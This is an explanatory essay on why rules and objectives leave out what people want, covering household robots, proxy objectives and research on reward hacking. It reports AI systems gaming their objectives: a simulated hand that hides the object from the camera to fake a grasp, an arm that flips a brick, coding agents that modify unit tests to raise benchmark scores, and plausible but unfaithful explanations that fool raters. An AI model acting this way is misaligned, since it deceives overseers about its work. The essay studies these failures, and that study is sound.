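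Hubert Dreyfus argued in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* that rules cannot settle what is relevant. A practical rule holds only if other things are equal, and a machine needs another rule to work out whether they are. A machine told to "throw away papers left on the table" needs a rule for papers that matter. An official stamp might show that a paper matters, but then the machine needs a rule for advertisements that imitate official letters, and another for recognizing an imitation. Dreyfus thought this regress stops for people because they are already involved in a situation, and their bodies, needs and habits make some things stand out without any rule.

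The best reply is that the regress stops for machines too. Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in 1895 in which a tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a rule that permits it. The tortoise then demands a rule for using that rule, and so on forever. The usual moral is that a reasoner must at some point act without consulting another rule. Computer circuits do this when they add two numbers without consulting instructions on how to apply the rules of addition, and a trained network might respond to an official stamp just as directly. So neither people nor machines can consult a further rule for every rule they apply.

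This seems to defeat the claim that a rule-following machine is impossible in principle. But part of Dreyfus's point still holds, because a mechanism can stop the regress in the wrong place. The circuits will apply whatever test the engineers gave them, even one that saves advertisements and throws away tax forms. How well a mechanism handles new cases is an experimental question, and Dreyfus came to treat it partly as one. In the 1992 edition of his book, he took neural networks seriously because they didn't depend on explicit rules, but he doubted that, without human bodies and needs, they would generalize as people do.

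### Vehicles in the park

Sometimes it is unclear whether a word applies even when all the facts are known. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility *open texture* in 1945. He asked what people would say if a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had certainly died. People haven't decided whether such a creature would be a cat because they have never needed to.

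Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, but people can fix that for a given purpose by requiring at least 100 grains. They can't remove open texture this way, because the stricter definition will have unforeseen cases of its own.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In 1958 he discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly excludes cars but may or may not exclude bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. His critic Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working military truck that local people want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the rule's purpose gives little reason to exclude it, so Fuller doubted that wording alone settles even the easy cases. Experiments suggest that people use both wording and purpose to judge such cases. Wording counts for more overall, but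 purpose gains weight in quick judgments.

Hart argued that rule-makers can't avoid the problem because they can't foresee every combination of facts and because their own aims are partly unsettled. Someone who bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful may never have considered whether peace matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car.

Hart's point about aims also applies to the requirement itself. Defining the set $R$ as the final states that a family would accept assumes that the family has a view about every state. Suppose a robot clearing the table finds a half-finished jigsaw. The parents may have no opinion on whether the order covers it until the robot asks. If so, there was no answer that anyone could have written in beforehand.

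Hart still thought rules were useful, because most cases are plain and officials settle the others as they arise. A household can do the same if the robot notices that the jigsaw is an unsettled case. But a default rule about objects on tables doesn't mark the jigsaw as unsettled, so the robot puts it on the tray with the plates.

### Forty years of common sense

The largest attempt to write everything down was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Encyclopedias leave out what every reader already knows, such as that people have to be awake to eat. Lenat's staff wrote this kind of knowledge by hand in a logical language, hoping the program would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

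In 1986 Douglas Lenat estimated that Cyc, his project to encode common sense by hand, would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and other assertions, nearly 100 times as many, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat worked on it until he died in 2023.

Cyc's builders also gave up on a single consistent description of the world. They divided Cyc into contexts, so that Dracula can be a vampire in one while vampires are imaginary in another, and they made most of its rules defaults that other rules can override. Such a collection can grow without contradicting itself everywhere, but someone still has to write each exception.

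The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a catastrophic failure. Lenat disagreed and pointed to paying customers such as the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers find suitable patients for medical studies. In a 2023 paper, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could make language models more trustworthy because it reasons in explicit steps that people can inspect.

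That is a fair defence of explicit reasoning, but it doesn't show that the list is close to complete. In Cyc's case, an expert who had thought hard about common sense underestimated the number of statements by a factor of about 100. This doesn't prove that the list is endless, since the project's ambitions may have grown along with the list. Cyc's record is also only indirect evidence about a robot in a kitchen, because customers mostly used Cyc to answer questions.

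### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit looks much easier to write down than common sense, because the rule compares two numbers that are both available to the machine. In "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?", a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how easy it is.

Four academics asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits, as a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks. Each received the same speed records from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits, and had to write a program that found violations and issued mock tickets.

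One group of the students had to implement the letter of the law, another had to implement its intent, and the third worked from a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

For the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification reduced the differences within the group that received it but didn't remove them.

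A simple case shows how such a range can arise. Suppose a car drives 2 miles per hour over the limit for three minutes, and a computer records its speed once a second. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 180 tickets. One that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one, and one that allows a margin of 5 miles per hour, as many police officers do, issues none. All three use the recorded speed and the speed limit correctly. The students had to decide what counts as one offence because the law didn't define it, and police officers with speed guns had never needed a definition.

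*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that people wrote such laws on the unstated assumption that officials would use discretion and sometimes be lenient. Engineers can program some of that leniency. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. But engineers have to program each allowance in advance, whereas an officer at the roadside can decide to excuse a driver who is rushing to a hospital.

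The experiment's programmers were students without legal training, and professionals with more time might have agreed more. Agreement also wouldn't prove the programs right, since 52 identical programs could all be too harsh. Even so, the programs' results varied very widely for a rule most people would call exact.

Programmers can still misstate the law in code when someone with legal training helps them. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) had 15 teams turn part of the US bankruptcy code into software that would tell people how the law applied to them. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice, even when a law student had taken part, and they tended to present the law as stricter than it is. The participants didn't notice the errors in their own tools. They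 were students working in limited sessions, but the study is useful because the researchers recorded the work and could see that the partners often failed to explain their ways of reasoning to each other.

With practice, programmers may encode the same law more similarly. The blog post *ICAIL 2021* summarizes an experiment in which three engineers separately encoded the same legislation. In the cleaned results, the similarity of their rules rose from 16% in the first week to 38% in the second. With only three people and no standard measure of similarity, the exact figures mean little. The researchers also had no authoritative statement of what the legislators intended, so they couldn't tell whether the engineers were converging on the right reading.

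### Does a changing world defeat every encoding?

Austin Spizzirri, a philosopher at Belmont University, thinks that even a complete list would not be enough. In the February 2026 version of *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri argues that no written or learned encoding of human values, closed or not, can by itself keep an AI system reliably in line with those values as it becomes more capable and meets new situations.

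One of his three grounds is what he calls the *extended frame problem*. He argues that any fixed encoding of values will eventually fit badly, because the system's own operation creates situations that its designers could not anticipate. For example, designers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the designers' encoding doesn't distinguish between the two.

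The name is a little misleading. McCarthy and Hayes asked how to state concisely what an action leaves unchanged, and Reiter solved that problem for a large class of cases. Spizzirri's examples are closer to Waismann's cat, where an unforeseen case makes it unclear whether an established word still applies. Spizzirri adds that the machine itself may create such a case.

A robot can change what objects mean just by clearing the dinner table. If it does so every evening, the family may start leaving things there to get rid of them. A leaflet on the table used to mean that somebody was still reading it, and now it means that nobody wants it. The robot still follows the same rule about leaflets, though the original reason for the rule no longer holds. But washing plates does little to change what "clean" means, so the examples don't support the claim that *every* fixed encoding will stop fitting.

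People can revise the encoding when meanings change, but Spizzirri argues that the next change will make each revision outdated too. That may be right, but it doesn't mean the revised system fails in any serious way. If changes of meaning arise at an average rate $\lambda$, and people take an average time $D$ to notice and repair each one, the average number awaiting repair is $\lambda D$. With four changes a year and a month for each repair, that is one third. The number never stays at zero, but whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm an outdated encoding does in a month and whether anyone can undo it.

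His examples also support the case for revision. He explains the two meanings of "transparent" in ordinary English, so a designer could write that distinction into the next version. He grants that partly specifying processes and constraints and repeatedly revising them may work in practice. He prefers systems that develop values through interaction, but accepts that their designers would still have to specify training environments and standards of success.

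His other two grounds, which would apply even in an unchanging world, are that facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, and that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. Young's doctors, who disagree about which patients to treat, face the second problem. Both are serious difficulties for anyone who wants a single correct encoding of human values, but a robot doesn't need such an encoding to keep dry papers away from wet plates.

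The extended frame problem therefore shows that encodings of values need revision, but it doesn't prove in general that they must fail. The problem is most worrying where people can't detect that an encoding no longer fits. Spizzirri notes that people who rate a system's explanations can't reliably tell faithful ones from merely plausible ones, so they may keep approving the merely plausible ones. In that case $D$ has no upper limit, and errors accumulate however willing the designers are to correct them.

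## What does a robot do to the things its objective leaves out?

An encoding that no longer fits does more damage when a machine tries to maximize a score based on it. At the second party in the cup example, three lidded cups had loose lids by accident, and a robot with the rule "move the lidded cups" would have spilled those three. Suppose the hosts instead give the robot an objective that awards one point for every lidded cup that reaches the kitchen before midnight. The robot can earn more points by putting lids on the open cups. Resting a lid on a cup takes less time than pressing it down and earns the same point, so a robot that is good at raising its score will leave most of those lids loose.

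The rule and the objective both omit how tightly the lids fit. By the cell test, "lidded" covers some successes and some failures. Under the rule, the number of spills depends on how many loose lids happen to be around, but a robot pursuing the objective makes more loose lids because they take less effort. In general, a system that maximizes a score picks whichever case is easiest to produce, and that is often a failure.

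The things an objective leaves out are at risk only if protecting them takes time, space, energy or money that the robot could use to raise its score. If a robot is scored on how quickly it carries cups to the kitchen, a picture on the wall is safe, because damaging it wouldn't get the cups there any faster.

### Tidying and dinner

Suppose a household robot spends $a$ minutes tidying and $b$ minutes cooking each evening, with $a + b = 100$. The true value to the family is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, so each extra minute of a task helps less than the one before. The robot's objective includes only $a$. The robot starts with 20 minutes of tidying, and every day it moves one more minute from cooking to tidying.

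| Day | Tidying (the score) | Cooking | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 80 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

For the first month the family is better off every day, and the objective seems good. Then dinner gets worse. By day 60 the family is no better off than at the start, and by day 80 it has a spotless house and no dinner. The score rises every day, so anyone watching only the score would see nothing wrong. The robot stops cooking because cooking takes time it could spend raising the score, even though the objective doesn't penalize cooking.

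### When can the loss grow without limit?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. The robot's objective, which they call a proxy, includes only some of these attributes. The attributes compete for resources, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ increases with every attribute. In the example, $C$ is $a + b - 100$. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

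If this process settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the state wouldn't be final.

A floor on an omitted attribute can keep the loss tolerable, though. Cooking can't fall below zero minutes, and the family's value can't fall below 10. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no such limit. First, for every level of value $u$, the states that are both possible and at least as good as $u$ form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the first condition holds, then for any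 $u$, however terrible, there is some floor on the omitted attribute low enough that maximizing the proxy eventually takes the true value down to $u$ or below.

Replacing cooking with money shows what each condition does. Let $a$ be the dollars the robot spends on tidying and $b$ the balance in the family's account, with $a + b = 100$ and a true value of $10\sqrt{a} + b$. The best choice is $a = 25$, which gives 125. If the robot can't overdraw the account, it stops at $a = 100$ and the value is 100. If the bank allows an overdraft, the robot might spend 2,500 dollars, for a value of −1,900, or 10,000, for a value of −8,900. The loss is limited only by how far the bank lets the balance fall, so with no floor on the balance it would be unbounded.

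If the true value is instead $a + b$, a dollar's worth of tidying is always worth a dollar, and the value stays at 100 however deep the debt becomes. Compactness fails here because states with enormous spending and debt are possible and no worse than the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain that the damage typically comes from diminishing returns or rising costs, which make a trade worthwhile at first and harmful later.

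Their own example is a service that ranks videos, and it cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the ranking maximizes the sum of only the first two, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the others, a total of 14.1, when an even split would have given 20. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of the unbounded theorem, but the loss in it is limited, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.)

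For a household robot, the danger the theorem describes depends on how bad each thing left out of the objective can get. The robot can break only as many plates as the family owns, but it can also injure someone, which is far worse. The theorem also assumes that the robot is capable enough to maximize its score, but most robots in 2026 still struggle with tasks such as clearing a table.

### Which objectives are safe to maximize?

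The theorem depends on a particular kind of competition for resources. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it isn't hackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. Roughly, a proxy is unhackable only if the rooms it omits are together no more important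 than any single room it counts.

Ignoring differences in value between rooms can cause the same trouble. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. A proxy that gives each room 1 point is safe in this case. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (2 points, true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (1 point, true value 3).

Even the safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can randomize its actions. When the owner values all three rooms equally, at one point each, and the proxy ignores the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic and bedroom with 60% probability and otherwise does nothing averages 1.2 on both the proxy and the true objective. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen earns 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

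A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This is because a policy's total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of how often the robot takes that action in that state multiplied by the reward for doing so. We can picture the true reward and the proxy as two arrows in the space of these frequencies. Unless the arrows point the same way, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, and a robot that can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction can move that way. The same is true if we consider only policies that are nearly the best on the proxy,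 because the robot can still vary them.

If the robot has only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Designers could therefore restrict what the robot may do instead of perfecting its objective. This result applies when a correct reward exists but someone has written a different one, and not to tasks that no reward can express.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks any pair of policies the wrong way round, even a pair the robot would never come across. In their example, a dishwashing agent might solve climate change, which would earn a low score for dishes and a high true reward, but missing that outcome is not a concern when training an agent to wash dishes. So a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and others in which maximizing faulty proxies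 written by researchers led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

A narrow objective such as "clear the table" is almost always hackable when it stands in for people's broader values. The theorem therefore counts against the common hope that a robot given such an objective won't conflict with anything else people value. Whether the robot finds a conflict depends on how hard and how widely it searches.

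### A hand, a block and a bonus

Researchers saw robots find such conflicts in 2017. In one case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object without writing an objective, using the method described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one. From many such choices, a network learns to predict which clip people would prefer, and its predictions become the score. According to the paper, 5,000 of these choices take about five hours.

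According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators saw a flat picture in which a hand in front of the object looked like a hand around it. By the cell test, the picture was too poor a vocabulary for the task. Training drove the robot towards the case the evaluators couldn't tell from a real grasp, because putting a hand in front of an object is much easier than closing fingers around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

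The other case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), in which a simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. According to DeepMind (2020), the designers wanted the red brick on top of the blue one, so they rewarded the arm for the height of the red brick's underside when the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm instead earned the reward by turning the red brick over so that its underside faced upwards.

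A comment under the forum version of the article *Specification gaming*, apparently by one of its writers, corrects a detail. The arm got a fixed bonus once the brick's underside was more than 3 centimetres up, not a reward that grew with height. The bonus was meant to help the robot learn to grasp the brick. Stacking takes several skills, and a robot that earns nothing until it has mastered all of them may never start learning, so designers often reward the steps along the way. In this case, the robot found an easier way to earn the bonus than grasping the brick.

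*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows in a simple model how badly this can go. Reaching the real goal earns a large reward $M$, but the robot must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn again. The designer also gives a small reward of $M/20$ for each step the robot spends at a useful halfway point. If each trip to the goal, including the wait afterward, takes more than 20 steps, the robot earns more on average by staying at the halfway point forever, so a robot that maximizes its score never reaches the goal. The Lego designers' mistake was different in detail, but they also rewarded a means to the goal, and their robot could score well without achieving the goal itself.

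Neither 2017 case did any harm, and both took place in simulation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that people can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they also mention recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to raise their benchmark results. Those agents are far more capable than the Lego arm, so the problem hasn't gone away as systems have improved. But they work on software, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what a robot with a gripper would do.

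### Why more cameras don't define a grasp

A second camera at the side would have shown that the hand was not grasping the object, but the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the problem is more than a lack of data. He argues that people value things in their own model of the world, such as a grasped object, a clean plate or a contented child. An objective has to be computed from data such as pixels or clicks, which are not themselves the things people value.

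In *Alignment as Translation*, Wentworth imagines that computing power and sensors cost nothing. Software could then model the physical world perfectly, down to the atoms, and predict almost anything. The model still wouldn't contain the idea of a tree or a cat, because it could predict the atoms without grouping them into such things. Someone would have to translate what people want into the model's terms. For the robot hand, that means stating which arrangements of atoms count as a grasp, including whether an object resting on the knuckles does.

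Rewarding a robot for results doesn't avoid the translation. Wentworth compares it to paying Korean speakers whenever they happen to translate an English sentence correctly, without telling them that this is the job. Someone has to check the translations, and a person who could check every one would already have most of what the translators were supposed to supply. The robot hand's evaluators also rewarded results, but they chose the wrong ones.

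The argument is strongest against the idea that better sensors will settle what an instruction means, but weaker as a prediction about actual machines. A commenter objects that an AI system would probably model the world at many levels at once, as people do, and not only in atoms. Wentworth agrees that systems with limited data and computing power will often do so, but he sees no reason to expect their categories to match ours, except where the structure of the world favours certain categories. "Cup" is a fairly good candidate for a shared category, since a cup holds together when moved, which is useful to both people and robots. "Rubbish" is a worse one, because whether a piece of paper is rubbish depends on what somebody plans to do with it.

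People can also choose data that is harder to fake. If the evaluators had judged clips in which the hand then lifted, the trick would have failed, because an object that was only behind the hand would have stayed on the table instead of rising with it. Such clips still wouldn't define a grasp, but the robot would have had to find a harder way to fake one.

### The worker who walks around the vase

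People also give incomplete objectives to one another. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward with an employment contract. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each side must do and receive in every possible circumstance. Almost no real contract is complete, because the writers can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to prove in court. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars can look complete even though the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

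Most of these reasons also apply to robots. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in writing a reward are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should plan for them.

Economists have also studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better. In the example of the tidying robot, the equivalent of a fixed salary would keep the split at 20 and 80 minutes, which is better than the eventual result of fully rewarding the robot for tidying.

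For robots, weaker incentives help only if something else in the design counteracts those incentives. A teacher whose bonus is halved gives more weight to the other things she cares about, but a robot that maximizes only its score has nothing else to weigh, so halving every reward leaves its best plan unchanged.

People have reasons to avoid damage that their instructions don't mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then finds a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward covers only boxes. A person whose contract covers only boxes would walk around it, because she knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or get a bad name, and she would also feel guilty. Law and custom have added unwritten terms to her contract. Smith thought that common sense filled the gaps in the refrigerator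 contract, and on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account, common sense works partly because courts, employers and neighbours enforce it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can consult these outside norms too. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) similarly proposes training AI systems on legal standards and on how courts interpret them. This could help with vases, where norms are fairly clear, but much less with a hand-painted plate that one family puts in the dishwasher and another never would. A robot that can identify the norm also needs an incentive to follow it when breaking it would raise the robot's score. The box carrier has one because she would bear some of the consequences.

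### How hard should a robot push?

These results all concern a robot that pushes its score very far. The tidying robot helped the family for 30 days, so one response is to stop it early or make it pursue its score less aggressively.

One way to do this is to charge the robot for departing from its usual behaviour. Suppose its objective is

$$a - \frac{(a-20)^2}{k}$$

where a larger $k$ means a smaller charge. The robot then chooses $a = 20 + k/2$, up to the limit of 100. With $k = 60$ it tidies for exactly 50 minutes, which is best for the family. With $k = 120$ it tidies for 80, and the family gains nothing. From $k = 160$ upwards the charge might as well not exist. The method works, but only within a range, and the objective doesn't tell the designer where the range is. Somebody has to look at the dinners.

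Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information about people's wishes a designer can put into an objective, some objective within that limit will improve on the system's initial behaviour, provided that the system optimizes it weakly enough and stays close to that behaviour. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a suitable objective and a suitable limit on optimization exist, but not that a designer will find them.

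They pair it with a warning about very capable systems. A humanoid robot that runs on an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. An extremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary score might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. In their model the danger comes from competence, and an objective can be safe to maximize only if it contains at least

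$$\frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits of information about what people want. Here $p$ is the best average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the average value that results from maximizing an arbitrary score. The factor $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart these two values are, as though each were the probability of a yes. The objective has to identify good outcomes, and it has to identify about $1/p$ of them, because most will turn out to be unattainable.

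The size of the bound depends on the values chosen. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second factor is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitively large figure by supposing that it might take terabytes to identify a single outcome. The bound is only a minimum, so a small value doesn't show that a small objective would be safe.

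The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Learning that a broken cup is bad would then teach the robot nothing about broken plates. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a value, and the paper argues that the number of groups would still be huge. That number may be huge for everything a superhuman system could do to the world, but in a kitchen, a few general preferences cover many cases. The theorem therefore seems a better guide to superhuman systems than to household robots.

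It also concerns only objectives that score outcomes. A robot that has learned to copy people's movements isn't searching for the easiest way to raise a score, so it has less reason to put its hand in front of the camera. But Marklund and colleagues point out that scoring outcomes is what lets a machine find methods people don't know.

The other main response is to correct the robot often, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when this succeeds. It fails in the worst case, where the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up one thing only when it gets more of another in return. They show that a person can then guarantee improvement by naming the attributes that matter most at the moment, letting the robot change things a little, and choosing again. At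 the start of the tidying example, one more minute of tidying adds about 0.11 to the family's value and one less minute of cooking takes away about 0.06, so the family should name tidying. On day 30 the gain and the loss are equal, and the robot should stop.

The robot must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the objective. The family must also notice what the objective left out, and a missing tax form is easier to overlook than a missing dinner. Their experience in the first month misleadingly suggests that more tidying is better. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

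How early people should step in depends partly on what they count as failure. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as reward hacking only if it does worse than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. By that standard, the tidying robot isn't reward hacking until day 60, although it has been making things worse since day 30. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of failure can't happen with a proxy that people have repaired with feedback. This guarantee is useful, but it only compares the result with the base policy. If that policy is the original 20 minutes of tidying, the family could still end up worse off than it was on day 30.

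A commenter on Wentworth's post estimates that making AI systems act slowly and reversibly would remove about 95% of the problems. People could let a system do simple tasks under supervision, and relax the supervision as they fixed the errors. Wentworth doubts this would be enough, because people want many things done quickly and human checks make them expensive. He also expects most of the risk to come from the remaining 5%, which would be errors too rare to show up in testing or too obscure for the person checking to recognize.

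For a robot that clears tables, the commenter's approach looks good, since most mistakes there are small and somebody soon finds them. But "reversible" also has to be defined for the robot. Putting a letter in the recycling bin, for example, is reversible only until the truck comes, so the robot's objective would have to account for the truck.

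## Do sensing and learning supply what the words leave out?

A robot would need no instruction about the truck if it had already learned how recycling works, whether from millions of web pages or from a camera facing the street. Many roboticists expect sensing and learning to supply most of what instructions leave out, because a robot that observes and learns depends much less on what somebody remembered to write down.

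### Horses, stripes and dictionaries

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as code-breakers have done with ancient scripts. A person with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next forever. Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is stuck in the same way. Its symbols mean something to the people who read them, but the program works only with their shapes.

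Harnad rejects some researchers' reply that the program just needed a camera. He argues that picking out the things symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition, so it can't be left to a plug-in device. In his scheme, a system first keeps copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. It then learns which features in these copies distinguish horses from things it might confuse with them, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. He suggests that neural networks could learn these features from examples if they got feedback on the right names. Other names can then be learned from definitions. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize a zebra at first sight.

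Camera software now learns what a cup is in roughly this way. But Harnad notes that the filter resolves confusion only provisionally, among the alternatives the network has met so far. For example, "horse with stripes" also fits a horse in a striped blanket. Likewise, a robot that learned "rubbish" from peel, wrappers and crumpled flyers has a good filter for those, but it never had to tell a flyer from a tax form. The examples determine which things the robot links to a word, and somebody chose and named those examples.

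### The can collector

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to do without most of the symbols. He removed the model that Smith had drawn between the computer and the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argues that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that the robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

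Rodney Brooks's robots ran on layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors, and a higher layer could briefly override a lower one. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. A laser system looked for shapes like soda cans and drove the robot until its arm faced one. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and started to search when the wheels stopped, without any message from the laser system that a can was there. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed and the arm drew back. Herbert was hard to confuse because it stored no description of the can that could go out of date if someone moved it. If someone put a can straight into the hand, the robot carried on as though it had found the can itself.

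But nobody could tell Herbert what to do. Its purpose was built into its programs and the copper wires that connected them, and its grasp reflex couldn't distinguish a can from a candlestick. A later robot, Toto, could take simple instructions. It built up a map of landmarks as it followed walls and corridors, and a person could send it to a place by pressing buttons on a small panel. An instruction such as "Clear the table, but leave the glass if its owner is coming back" would have needed far more than extra buttons.

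When people objected, as they often did, that his robots couldn't do some particular thing, Brooks replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains. He asked them to let his approach grow step by step, as they had let the symbolic one. That was a fair request in 1990, but instructions still pose a difficulty because they concern states that don't exist yet. A camera can show the table as it is but not as the family wants it, and it can show that a vase was fragile only after the vase has broken. Sensing is excellent for learning facts about the present, such as where the walls are and whether the can has moved, but a robot needs something else for consequences and wishes.

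Brooks also observed that the right description of a scene depends on the task. A monkey trying to reach a bunch of bananas needs to register boxes, bananas and what is above what, but it needs quite different information to decide whether the bananas are rotten. So even a robot that senses everything has to leave out some details, as Smith's models do.

### How much of the physical world is in text?

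Unlike Herbert, language models are trained on text about almost everything and, in their original form, receive no sensory input. In *Language writ large*, written after ChatGPT appeared, Harnad still holds that such a model completely lacks the links that connect a person's words to things. He suggests that it does so well without them because of regularities in human language at very large scale.

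Researchers can measure some of what words leave out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, Nature Human Behaviour) compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Participants had rated, for example, how exciting a word is, or how much they experience the thing it refers to by smell or through movements of the torso. Four models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini) got the same instructions, and each rated the words four times.

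People don't agree perfectly about how much a flower involves the torso, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with a person to the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as excitement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
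| Senses, such as smell | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Movements, such as those of the torso | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement between the models and people thus falls as the questions concern the body more directly. A second analysis compared how models and people arranged words relative to one another, such as whether they placed pasta nearer to noodles than to roses. The match was weakest for movement in the ChatGPT models. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, came closer to people on visual ratings, but they differ from the older models in other ways too, so the images may not fully explain the closer match.

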